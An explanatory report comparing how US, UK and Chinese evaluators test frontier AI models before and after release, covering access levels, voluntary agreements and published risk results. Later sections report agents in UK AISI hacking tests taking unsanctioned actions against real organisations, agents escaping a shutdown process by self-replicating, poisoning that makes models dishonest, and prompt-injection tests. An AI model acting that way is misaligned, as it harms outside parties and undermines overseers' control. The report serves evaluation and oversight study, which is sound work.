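# Testing frontier AI models before and after release: Chinese evaluators and the US and UK institutes

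## What changes when a model is tested before its release rather than after?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers and outside testers both check these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or get through the hard steps of making a biological weapon. Some outside testing happens before public release, which requires the developer to grant pre-deployment access. Testing after release doesn't require the developer's agreement, because the tester can pay for access like any other customer or, with some models, download the model itself.

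US and UK government institutes negotiate for early access to their partners' models, while Chinese research groups mostly test models that are already public. The timing matters mainly because it affects what a developer can do about a bad result. Before release, the developer can retrain the model, add protections, or postpone or cancel the launch. After release, it has fewer options, and almost none if anyone can download the model.

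The US tester is CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) uses a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British tester is UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. On the Chinese side, Concordia AI is an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, and Shanghai AI Lab is a research laboratory. The two jointly wrote a general framework for managing frontier AI risks.

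Early access depends partly on politics. The US government asks companies for previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had also asked US developers not to show unreleased models to UK AISI but had dropped the request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

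### Some terms

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August 2026, has 753 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download its weights.

A public API is a paid interface that sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers and returns its answers. A bank that builds a chatbot through a public API never holds a copy of the model.

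Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account checks meant to stop harmful use. If a user asks for working malware, the model might refuse because of its training, or a separate filter might block the request before it reaches the model.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes one common format, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model is scored on whether it finds a "flag" hidden inside a target computer system.

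Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. A model that fails with a plain prompt may succeed once the tester rewords the task, gives it software tools, or trains it a little further on similar problems. In an early account, the AI Security Institute admitted it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

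### One model from training to download

GLM-5.3 is a good example because its developer, the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), released it in steps. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, it shares its base model with the earlier GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows the first long run. The model's hacking ability also grew faster than Z.ai expected, according to the card. Z.ai must have expected some improvement, since it had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

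During training, normally only the developer's staff can test a model, unless the company gives outsiders a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through). The developer can still change anything about the model at this point, including what it learns. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Concordia AI and Z.ai, rates filtering hazardous training data among the most durable protections for an open-weight model, because no later user can reactivate an ability that the model never acquired. It also acknowledges that filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it later. For GLM-5.3, much of the opportunity to change what the model learned had passed once the shared base model was trained.

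The finished model then goes through a period of internal use, when it runs only inside the company. Staff can test it as intensively as they like, and the company can still add safeguards or cancel the release. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting real vulnerabilities, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. A developer planning to publish weights can also attack its own model at this stage. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and found the model only 1.2 percentage points behind its best closed model on a test of hands-on biological know-how.

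On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights, saying it needed two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Meanwhile, it let selected security partners use the model "in controlled environments", according to Axios. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities among those who tested the model with the company, along with security firms such as Qi An Xin and Venustech. Partner access brings in more testers, but the developer chooses them. The company can still fix the problems they find before the wider public can use the model.

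Z.ai then opened wider access and an API, and planned to release the weights last, following the order that Tse and colleagues describe. Once a model has a public API, any customer the developer accepts can test it, but only in the form that every customer gets. The developer still controls the servers, so it can quickly tighten a filter, close an abusive account or switch the model off.

Anthropic had to withdraw two released models in June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company could comply immediately only by disabling both models for every customer. The launch had been three days earlier, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic believed the order was prompted by a jailbreak, a technique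 for bypassing safeguards, and considered the response disproportionate. The US government and UK AISI had both tested Fable's safeguards before launch, as part of an effort that took thousands of hours, but this did not prevent a dispute over a new jailbreak within days. Anthropic could still disable the models because they ran on servers it controlled.

GLM-5.3's weights went up on the download site Hugging Face on 28 August, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported. Z.ai had already acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model after that. The download page has since shown 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three that other people had trained further. The count overstates how many people or teams have the model, since one team may download the files many times, but a few dozen copies would be enough to make recalling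 it impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this irreversibility as one of the main differences between open and closed models.

Z.ai can still publish a corrected version. The host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, but a fix to an open-weight model helps only if downstream users choose to install it, as Tse and colleagues point out. An attacker has no reason to install it. If tests after publication show that the risk is unacceptable, Tse and colleagues see helping the rest of society defend itself as the only option left.

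Testing after release still has advantages. Publishing the weights lets many more people test the model, using the same tools that real attackers have. Results from before release also go out of date. The AI Security Institute tests models after deployment too, and cites new software tools, later updates and newly discovered ways around safeguards as reasons to test again. The version that outsiders test before release may also differ from the one released, if the developer keeps training it in the final weeks.

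### How deep the access goes

Testing a model before its release does not guarantee that a tester has enough access to examine it well. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: what the tester can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how long the tester has. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and relate them to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. They believe their levels match the three standards the Code uses to explain "appropriate", though they concede that the Code is open to interpretation.

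AL1 is black-box access. The tester sends prompts and reads the answers, including the model's written reasoning, but cannot look inside the model. Unlike a customer, the tester can switch off input and output filters and query a "helpful-only" variant that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer also shares the system prompt (the standing instructions the model runs under), the topics it left out of the training data, a list of safeguards and brief assurances about its own test results. The paper suggests that AL1 might suit a minor update or a new model that poses little systemic risk.

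At AL2, or grey-box access, the tester can also train the model further on data they choose, which is a direct way to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. They can see how the safety filters respond and read the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text it produces. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who sees only the answers might send thousands of prompts without seeing it, but one who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely a given wording is. The developer also gives the tester a detailed description of how it ran its own evaluations. Charnock and colleagues recommend AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability and consider it clearly feasible for companies today.

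AL3 is white-box access. Testers can read and change the model's internal states as it runs, retrain it towards any goal they define, and analyse the safety filters separately. They also get a detailed breakdown of the training data and the developer's full internal reports, including transcripts. AL3 is intended for models with a large jump in capability, where the decision to deploy depends on the test results, or for cases where privacy-preserving tools can protect the developer's secrets. When the paper was written, no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box access on a closed model.

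The scheme is somewhat inconsistent about time. The paper describes AL1 as leaving too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, yet it lists at least 20 business days for AL1, the same as for AL2 and the period the Code treats as adequate for most evaluations. Only AL3 calls for more. In practice, evaluators have had much less time than any of these levels provide. UK AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

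### Early is not the same as deep

Charnock and colleagues also have a category below AL1, "no external access before deployment", in which outsiders can test only the commercial product, with its filters and prompt limits in place. This describes closed models well but not open-weight ones, because someone who tests an open-weight model after release can do things to it that no pre-release tester of a closed model has been able to do.

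| Case | When | What the tester can do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with UK AISI and Apollo Research | Before release | Query the model, without white-box access | Under a week |
| A closed model through its public API | After release | Send prompts with safeguards on | Until the developer changes or withdraws it |
| GLM-5.3 from its downloaded weights | After release | Read and alter any weight, train away refusals | No limit |
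| A closed model at AL3 | Before release | Read and alter the internals, inspect the filters | Over 20 business days, but untried as of January 2026 |

The testing period in the first row, less than a week, is short compared with the AI Security Institute's own early plan for its work. The plan allowed a few days to run light automated tests, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Standard tests, with some manual effort, would take one to two weeks, and the deepest tests, with expert attackers and sometimes human trials, could take several weeks. On that schedule, less than a week is enough for little more than the light tests. The plan predates the institute's change of name and described an ideal rather than actual practice, so the institute may well have become faster by the time it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

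The GLM-5.3 row also needs a qualification. A group that downloads the weights has white-box access to the model but not AL3, because the download doesn't include the training data or the developer's internal test reports. The group also needs hardware to run the model, for which KIberblick put the minimum at 217 GB and called the hurdle brutal. A small team without serious computing power therefore can't test the model at the depth that white-box access allows.

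How deep a pre-release test needs to go depends on whether the developer plans to release the weights. If the model will stay behind an API, a tester who tries to get past the safeguards from outside is in roughly the same position as a real attacker. If the weights will be released, attackers can retrain the model from the first day, so a test that only sends prompts will probably understate the danger. Tse and colleagues therefore want audits of open-weight models to include full access to the weights and internal states, and they call testing under hostile retraining a necessary step before release. Z.ai's "controlled environments" show that its partners tested the model early and under supervision, but not whether they could retrain it.

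## What do the US and UK institutes get before release, and on what terms?

The US and UK institutes can test some new models before release, often with some safeguards switched off. They have this access only because the developers agreed to it. Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

### The US agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, NIST announced that the institute had signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its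 British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

The US and UK institutes worked together at first. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published a report on each.

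On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the government had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The trade publication MeriTalk identifies the earlier partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

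Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. This matters because testers learn little about whether a model can write an exploit if it refuses to try. NIST didn't specify which safeguards developers reduce or remove, and because it said "frequently" rather than "always", some models may arrive with all of them in place.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, CAISI's group of national security experts from several agencies. Classified testing presumably lets them use questions about weapons or government networks that they couldn't enter on an ordinary company server. Most private testers couldn't use such questions, however much access a developer gave them.

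By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The number of models it tested before release could be well below 40, because the agreements also cover assessment after release and NIST gave only a combined total. NIST didn't name the models or break the total down by developer.

The stated purpose of the agreements has also changed. In 2024 NIST presented them as a way to advance the science of AI safety. In 2026 it emphasised national security and added the aim of giving the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". NIST named the British institute as a partner in the 2024 announcement but did not mention it in the 2026 one. CAISI now both tests the companies' models and serves as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI.

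The Next Web accurately described the May agreements as voluntary, with no basis in statute and no power for the government to block a release. But the US government, which CAISI works for, has other ways to influence a launch. In July 2026 the White House began dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest frontier models, which developers had previously decided themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. It had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't give approval for private companies' releases. Still, in June 2026 a government order had led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer.

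### The British arrangement

UK AISI dates from November 2023 and is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The minister Kanishka Narayan said that by October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, before and after deployment, in voluntary collaboration with the leading developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the institute was receiving pre-deployment access to recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported. The list did not include Microsoft or xAI, which had signed with CAISI two months earlier. "Core" probably excludes minor updates, but it could exclude more.

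Outsiders can't easily check which models the institute has tested before release. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

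UK AISI has publicly described one privilege that ordinary customers don't have. Its *Incident Report*, about a set of hacking tests in July 2026, says the institute can disable developers' filters because it is a "trusted testing partner". The privilege continues after launch, since the July tests included Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Like the rest of the arrangement, it depends on the developer's consent.

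The UK institute can easily lose its early access. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. At the time, Anthropic was offering the model only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access to others.

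On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026) linked the request to that week's launches in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official explained that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models, and that "they're American companies".

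The request only delayed British access, but a delay can defeat the purpose of testing before release. If the US review ends on launch day, the British test happens after release. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times. UK AISI therefore depends on the goodwill of a few companies and on the US government not objecting. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment work, but think its whole operating model was under threat.

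### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

The British government once planned to give UK AISI a statutory footing. It promised this in its response to an earlier parliamentary report, where it also agreed that AI needed its own legislation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The plan was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, and would not necessarily have given it the right to demand a model.

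Pressure for such a right grew in the summer of 2026. In July a research group called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing and set conditions for public release, MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. A parliamentary committee then wrote to ministers to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. UK AISI's own tests went wrong a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Narayan had told MPs on 8 July, before either incident, that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. In early August the government still hadn't committed to replacing the voluntary system, according to eWeek.

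A law would have to define what the company must submit. eWeek asked whether a test should cover the bare model or an agent, meaning a model that can use tools, log in to accounts and take actions over a network. The two can behave very differently, and the summer's incidents all involved agents. If the law required only the bare model, a company could comply and then launch a product that nobody outside the company had tested.

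In November, MPs supported closing the gap. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee rightly treats the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap. With only the power of access, UK AISI could insist on testing a model but could not stop the company from releasing it, even if the institute found something alarming.

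But on 6 December the government rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that the US and China dominate frontier development and warned that Britain could lose access to technology built abroad if it regulated alone.

Reynolds's argument has some merit. A duty that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have reached Mythos 5.1 in early September, because Anthropic wasn't selling it there. Later that month, British law would also have required the companies to give early access while the White House was asking them to refuse it. But the argument is weaker for models that the companies do want to sell in Britain, where they would have to weigh the burden of a test against the loss of a large market. Both sides are guessing about whether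 the companies would stay away, and nobody has tried it.

### One evaluation, from request to publication

The limits of the voluntary system are easiest to see in an example. Suppose an American company plans to launch a closed model next month, and both institutes want to test it.

Pre-release access begins with a request or an offer. The company decides whether to agree, and since September 2026 it has had reason to check the White House's view before giving UK AISI access. Mythos 5.1 did not get past this stage with UK AISI.

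The company then supplies a version of the model. Before release, testers typically work on a development checkpoint, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The company chooses the checkpoint, which safeguards to remove, and how long the testers have, which can be only days.

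The access that the institutes have described looks like AL1, or black-box access with the filters off, on the three-level scale that Charnock and colleagues proposed. Neither NIST's May announcement nor UK AISI's incident report mentions retraining a model or reading its weights. The institutes may sometimes get more access, but the phrase "reduced or removed safeguards" isn't evidence that they do. Developers' descriptions of access are also hard to compare. Hurel and colleagues use the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, but they put the system prompt and the model's raw written reasoning at AL2, while the original scale has both at AL1. A company that reports "AL1 access" could therefore mean access with or without those two items.

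The institute chooses the tasks and how many times to run them. For its July 2026 evaluation, UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. It also chose to give the models open internet access. In the US, staff from other agencies may join the testing. The developer has little say over what is tested, and this is probably the strongest part of the arrangement, since a company that only tests itself can miss problems it didn't think to test for.

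Next, the institute tells the developer what it found. UK AISI suggests mitigations, and its findings lead to "tangible changes" before deployment, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. CAISI's agreements support "voluntary product improvements". The company decides whether to make changes and whether to launch, so its view prevails if it disagrees with the institute about how dangerous the model is. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee complains that in the British system, voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the two assessments differ.

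The institutes may publish their results as a last step, but governments have disclosed much less about this step than about the others. NIST's announcements contain no promise to publish results and no rule on whether a company can edit or delay a report. The British government won't confirm which models its institute is testing. A full public report is unlikely for work done in a classified environment. If there is no report on a new model, readers therefore can't tell whether the institute tested it without publishing the results or never had access to it.

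### Private evaluators inside the companies

Some private evaluators have recently obtained better terms than the institutes in some respects. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and how risky they are. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and it compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

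The comparison with banking is generous to Anthropic, because the law requires bank examiners to be there and their regulator can impose penalties, whereas METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. Still, someone with employee-like access can learn things that prompting would not reveal, such as how the company uses a model internally before outsiders have heard of it. The explicit bar on vetoes also gives METR a clearer right to publish than any that NIST's announcements describe for CAISI.

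OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

How much these rights matter will depend on how the companies use them. Trade secrets and the number of failed tests might both count as confidential. Redacting a trade secret does the public little harm, but redacting the number of failed tests could make a report useless. A delay could give OpenAI time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, or let it keep bad news from the public until after a launch. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR.

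### What privileged access costs

METR and both governments' institutes will need access to future models, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make them. A company can respond to an unwelcome report by granting less access next time, without giving a reason. Groups that download open-weight models don't face this risk. The incentive doesn't prove that METR or either institute has softened a finding, and UK AISI did publish a detailed and unflattering account of what Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did in its July tests.

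Access also creates security risks for the developer. Hurel and colleagues used workshops and consultations with 39 experts to sort these risks into seven categories. In the three most serious, someone steals a working copy of the model, learns enough about its training to rebuild it, or secretly alters it. The other four are attempts to bypass the safeguards, stolen login details, accidental exposure, and access that stays open after the test ends. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in the subject, but Hurel and colleagues oppose a blanket restriction on access and want the protections to match the risks of each kind of test.

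Their best example of what can go wrong is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta shared the model with approved outside researchers without properly restricting access, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But the evidence that evaluators in particular leak things is thin. Most of their other examples come from ordinary cybersecurity rather than from outside evaluations, and they acknowledge that some of the threats remain hypothetical.

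The trade-off still exists, because a thief and a tester often want the same information. For example, someone who collected enough of the probabilities that a grey-box tester reads could train an imitation of the model, which is known as distillation. Hurel and colleagues add that even access that seems low-risk can lead to something more serious. Their paper covers private evaluators of closed models, not government ones, but a password stolen from a government tester would presumably be just as useful to an attacker.

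The paper, published in May 2026, also mentions the risk that the model itself misbehaves, but focuses mostly on human failings. UK AISI encountered this kind of misbehaviour two months later.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in UK AISI's hacking tests went outside the limits of the tests and took actions aimed at real people and organisations. The institute catalogued 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The institute investigated and found no resulting real-world harm. It had stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but by then the behaviour had been going on for days.

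| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate of nine runs in 43, about one in five, is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and some later agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The institute had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going out of bounds. That can't fully explain the actions, because some agents did the same thing with correct instructions.

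The institute's privileged access contributed to this, because it let the institute turn off the developers' hacking filters and test configurations that were not commercially available. Its other choices mattered at least as much. It gave the agents access to the open internet and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Private testers have had similar trouble. On 6 August, according to eWeek, Meta disclosed that a misconfigured test by the security firm Irregular had let one of Meta's models reach the internet and exploit a vulnerability in an outside service.

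UK AISI is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring, and it plans to have METR review the incident independently. It hasn't announced that it will leave the filters on. Leaving them on would make its tests safer to run, but the tests would reveal less about what the model could do for an attacker who got around them.

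## How do Chinese research groups test models after release?

Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and Fudan University all test American and Chinese models that are already public. They choose their own tests and decide when to publish. They usually put many models through the same tests, so their reports are better for comparing models than for examining any one closely.

### Red and yellow lines

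Shanghai AI Lab published its first large risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in July 2025. It covered 18 models that were available by 10 July. Thirteen were open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. The other five were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and not all were the strongest on sale. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, was the small model in its series.

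The report applies the general framework that the Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. The framework sets red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that describe concrete ways a model could help bring those outcomes about.

The Laboratory sets its lines by considering the setting the model runs in, who or what might cause the harm, and what the model would need to be able to do. For hacking, the scenario might be a criminal gang that gives an agent access to a company's network. The yellow line would then depend on whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in that network without help. Tse and colleagues' later framework for open-weight models adds a fourth consideration, how well society could withstand the harm.

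The lines sort models into three zones. Green models are suitable for routine use with monitoring, yellow models need stronger protections and a controlled release, and developers of red models should suspend development or deployment. No model was in the red zone in July 2025.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green |
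| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

The Laboratory did not assign collusion between agents to a risk zone because the danger depends on the social system around the agents as well as on what each model can do. Its result for biology and chemistry is the least certain. The tests measured hazardous knowledge, refusals and the ability to spot mistakes in lab protocols, and the Laboratory acknowledged that it would need detailed threat modelling to say more.

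The zones are worded like instructions for releasing a model, but every model in the report had already been released. A company could still tighten the controls on a yellow-rated model that it hosts. But anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1, so a "controlled deployment" was no longer possible, and a yellow rating was useful mainly as a warning about the next model.

The Laboratory's tools included Inspect, an open-source program that UK AISI built for running evaluations, though Chinese testers don't get the early access to models that UK AISI has.

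### The hacking tests of February 2026

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at the Laboratory, published version 1.5 of the report in February 2026. They chose 13 models available before 31 January, seven open-weight and six closed. The closed ones were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8. The team must have used these six through an API or a similar hosted service, because their weights aren't public. It could have run the seven open-weight models on its own machines or through one of the many companies that offer such models by API, and the "open-source" label doesn't show which it did.

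The update covers five of the original seven risk areas and leaves out biology and chemistry, where the 2025 results had been least certain.

To test hacking, the team used an expanded version of PACEbench, a set of 32 practice targets. Seventeen are single machines with one known flaw each. Seven are small networks, most of which mix vulnerable machines with harmless ones. In five others, the agent has to break into one machine to reach the next, and the last three put a firewall in front of a vulnerable website. The harmless machines are included because a real attacker has to find out whether there is a way in, while a player in an ordinary capture-the-flag challenge already knows that one exists.

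Every model ran inside the same agent software with the same hacking tools. Each model had five attempts at each target and needed to succeed only once. The team capped attempts at 80 steps for single-machine targets and 150 for all others, and it kept every target in an isolated container on local machines. This set-up was more cautious than the one UK AISI used five months later, which gave agents access to the open internet.

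Ten of the 13 models have published scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. Qwen3-Max was the best Chinese model at 0.190, and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 was the best open-weight model at 0.166. Claude's score for the single machines corresponds to solving ten of the 17. Adding harmless machines lowered the success rate considerably. No model finished the hardest chain, though Claude and Gemini 3 Pro broke into its first machine before getting stuck.

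The report contradicts itself about the firewalls. The text states that no model got past any of them, but the results table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight MiniMax-M2.1 a score of 0.333 on those targets, or one firewall out of three, and includes it in their totals. The Laboratory's web summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, repeats both versions. It also attributes the successes only to reasoning models, although its model list classifies MiniMax-M2.1 as "standard".

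Removing the disputed points would change the answer to whether an AI agent could get past an up-to-date firewall in January 2026, but not the order of the ten models. Other groups can check the result by running MiniMax-M2.1 on the same kind of target, because its weights are public. They can repeat the test with GPT-5.2 only as long as OpenAI keeps serving that version.

Liu and colleagues also concluded that reasoning models are consistently more dangerous in automated attacks. The four models they labelled as reasoning models took the top four places. But they labelled Gemini 3 Pro as standard, although Google was promoting it for improved reasoning, according to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter. Gemini came sixth with a score of 0.161, so counting it as a reasoning model weakens the pattern.

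Grok 4 scored only 0.012, solving one machine and nothing else. It may be bad at hacking, it may have refused the tasks, or it may have worked badly with that agent software. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have elicited the models' full abilities, so their scores are best read as a minimum.

The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on a different hacking benchmark, so GLM-4.7's score of 0.166 cannot be used to judge what the best open-weight models can do today.

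### Can an agent copy itself?

The self-replication test runs on a computer cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that starts and stops copies of programs across many machines. The agent has to keep its own service running while another process repeatedly shuts down copies of it. Starting more copies in the same place helps only briefly, because the process removes those too. The agent succeeds if it notices this and sets up a separate deployment that the process doesn't touch.

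Liu and colleagues report results for 21 model variants, counting some models twice, with reasoning mode on and off. Eighteen started at least one new copy in some runs, but only seven ever escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70% of runs with extended thinking off and 40% with it on. DeepSeek-V3 escaped in half of its runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made excess copies most often, exceeding three in 80% of runs, and escaped in only 20%.

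All 21 variants tested for self-replication come from the July 2025 model list. The February 2026 report therefore has no self-replication results for its 13 newer models, which include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

"Self-replication" is also a strong term for what the agents did. The Laboratory defines it as an agent copying its weights, code and running environment to other machines. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so a "copy" of a Claude agent could only be a second program that calls the same remote model. The published command logs suggest that the same was true of agents using open-weight models. In a run with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the agent launched its copies from a ready-made software package with "api-mode" in its name.

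The instructions told the agent that its main job was to keep the service available and that it must act if the number of copies fell. An agent that starts another copy is therefore doing what it was asked, which is weak evidence of a wish to survive. The overuse is more worrying, because an agent that takes far more machines than the job needs could cause real trouble on a shared system, whatever its reasons.

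### Experiments that need the weights

Most of these tests require only prompts and answers, but a few of the Laboratory's experiments depended on changing a model. In one, the team trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to resist manipulation, using 9,566 records of human behaviour. The training reduced the average shift in the models' opinions by 62% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger one. (The persuasion rates that motivated this look alarming, at 82% to 99% depending on the model, but any movement in the intended direction counted as a success.)

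In another experiment, bad examples making up 1% to 5% of the training data were enough to make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects. Customers who can only get answers from a model through an API can't run this kind of study, though some companies sell limited retraining as a service.

In a third experiment, the team followed agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own standing instructions. The team then tested the agents with 30 attacks hidden in web pages. Attacks succeeded less often than before the rewriting, and the team concluded that this kind of self-modification may not make agents less safe.

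That conclusion rests on very little evidence. The team gave all four models the same instructions, rewritten by an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1, so the experiment tested only one rewrite. MiniMax-M2.1's own improvement, from 3.33% to zero, was a difference of one attack out of 30. The agents had also been reading a forum where 34 of the 100 most popular posts were about safety awareness, and a forum less focused on safety might have taught them something else. All four models were open-weight, because practical constraints led Liu and colleagues to leave the best closed models out of this experiment.

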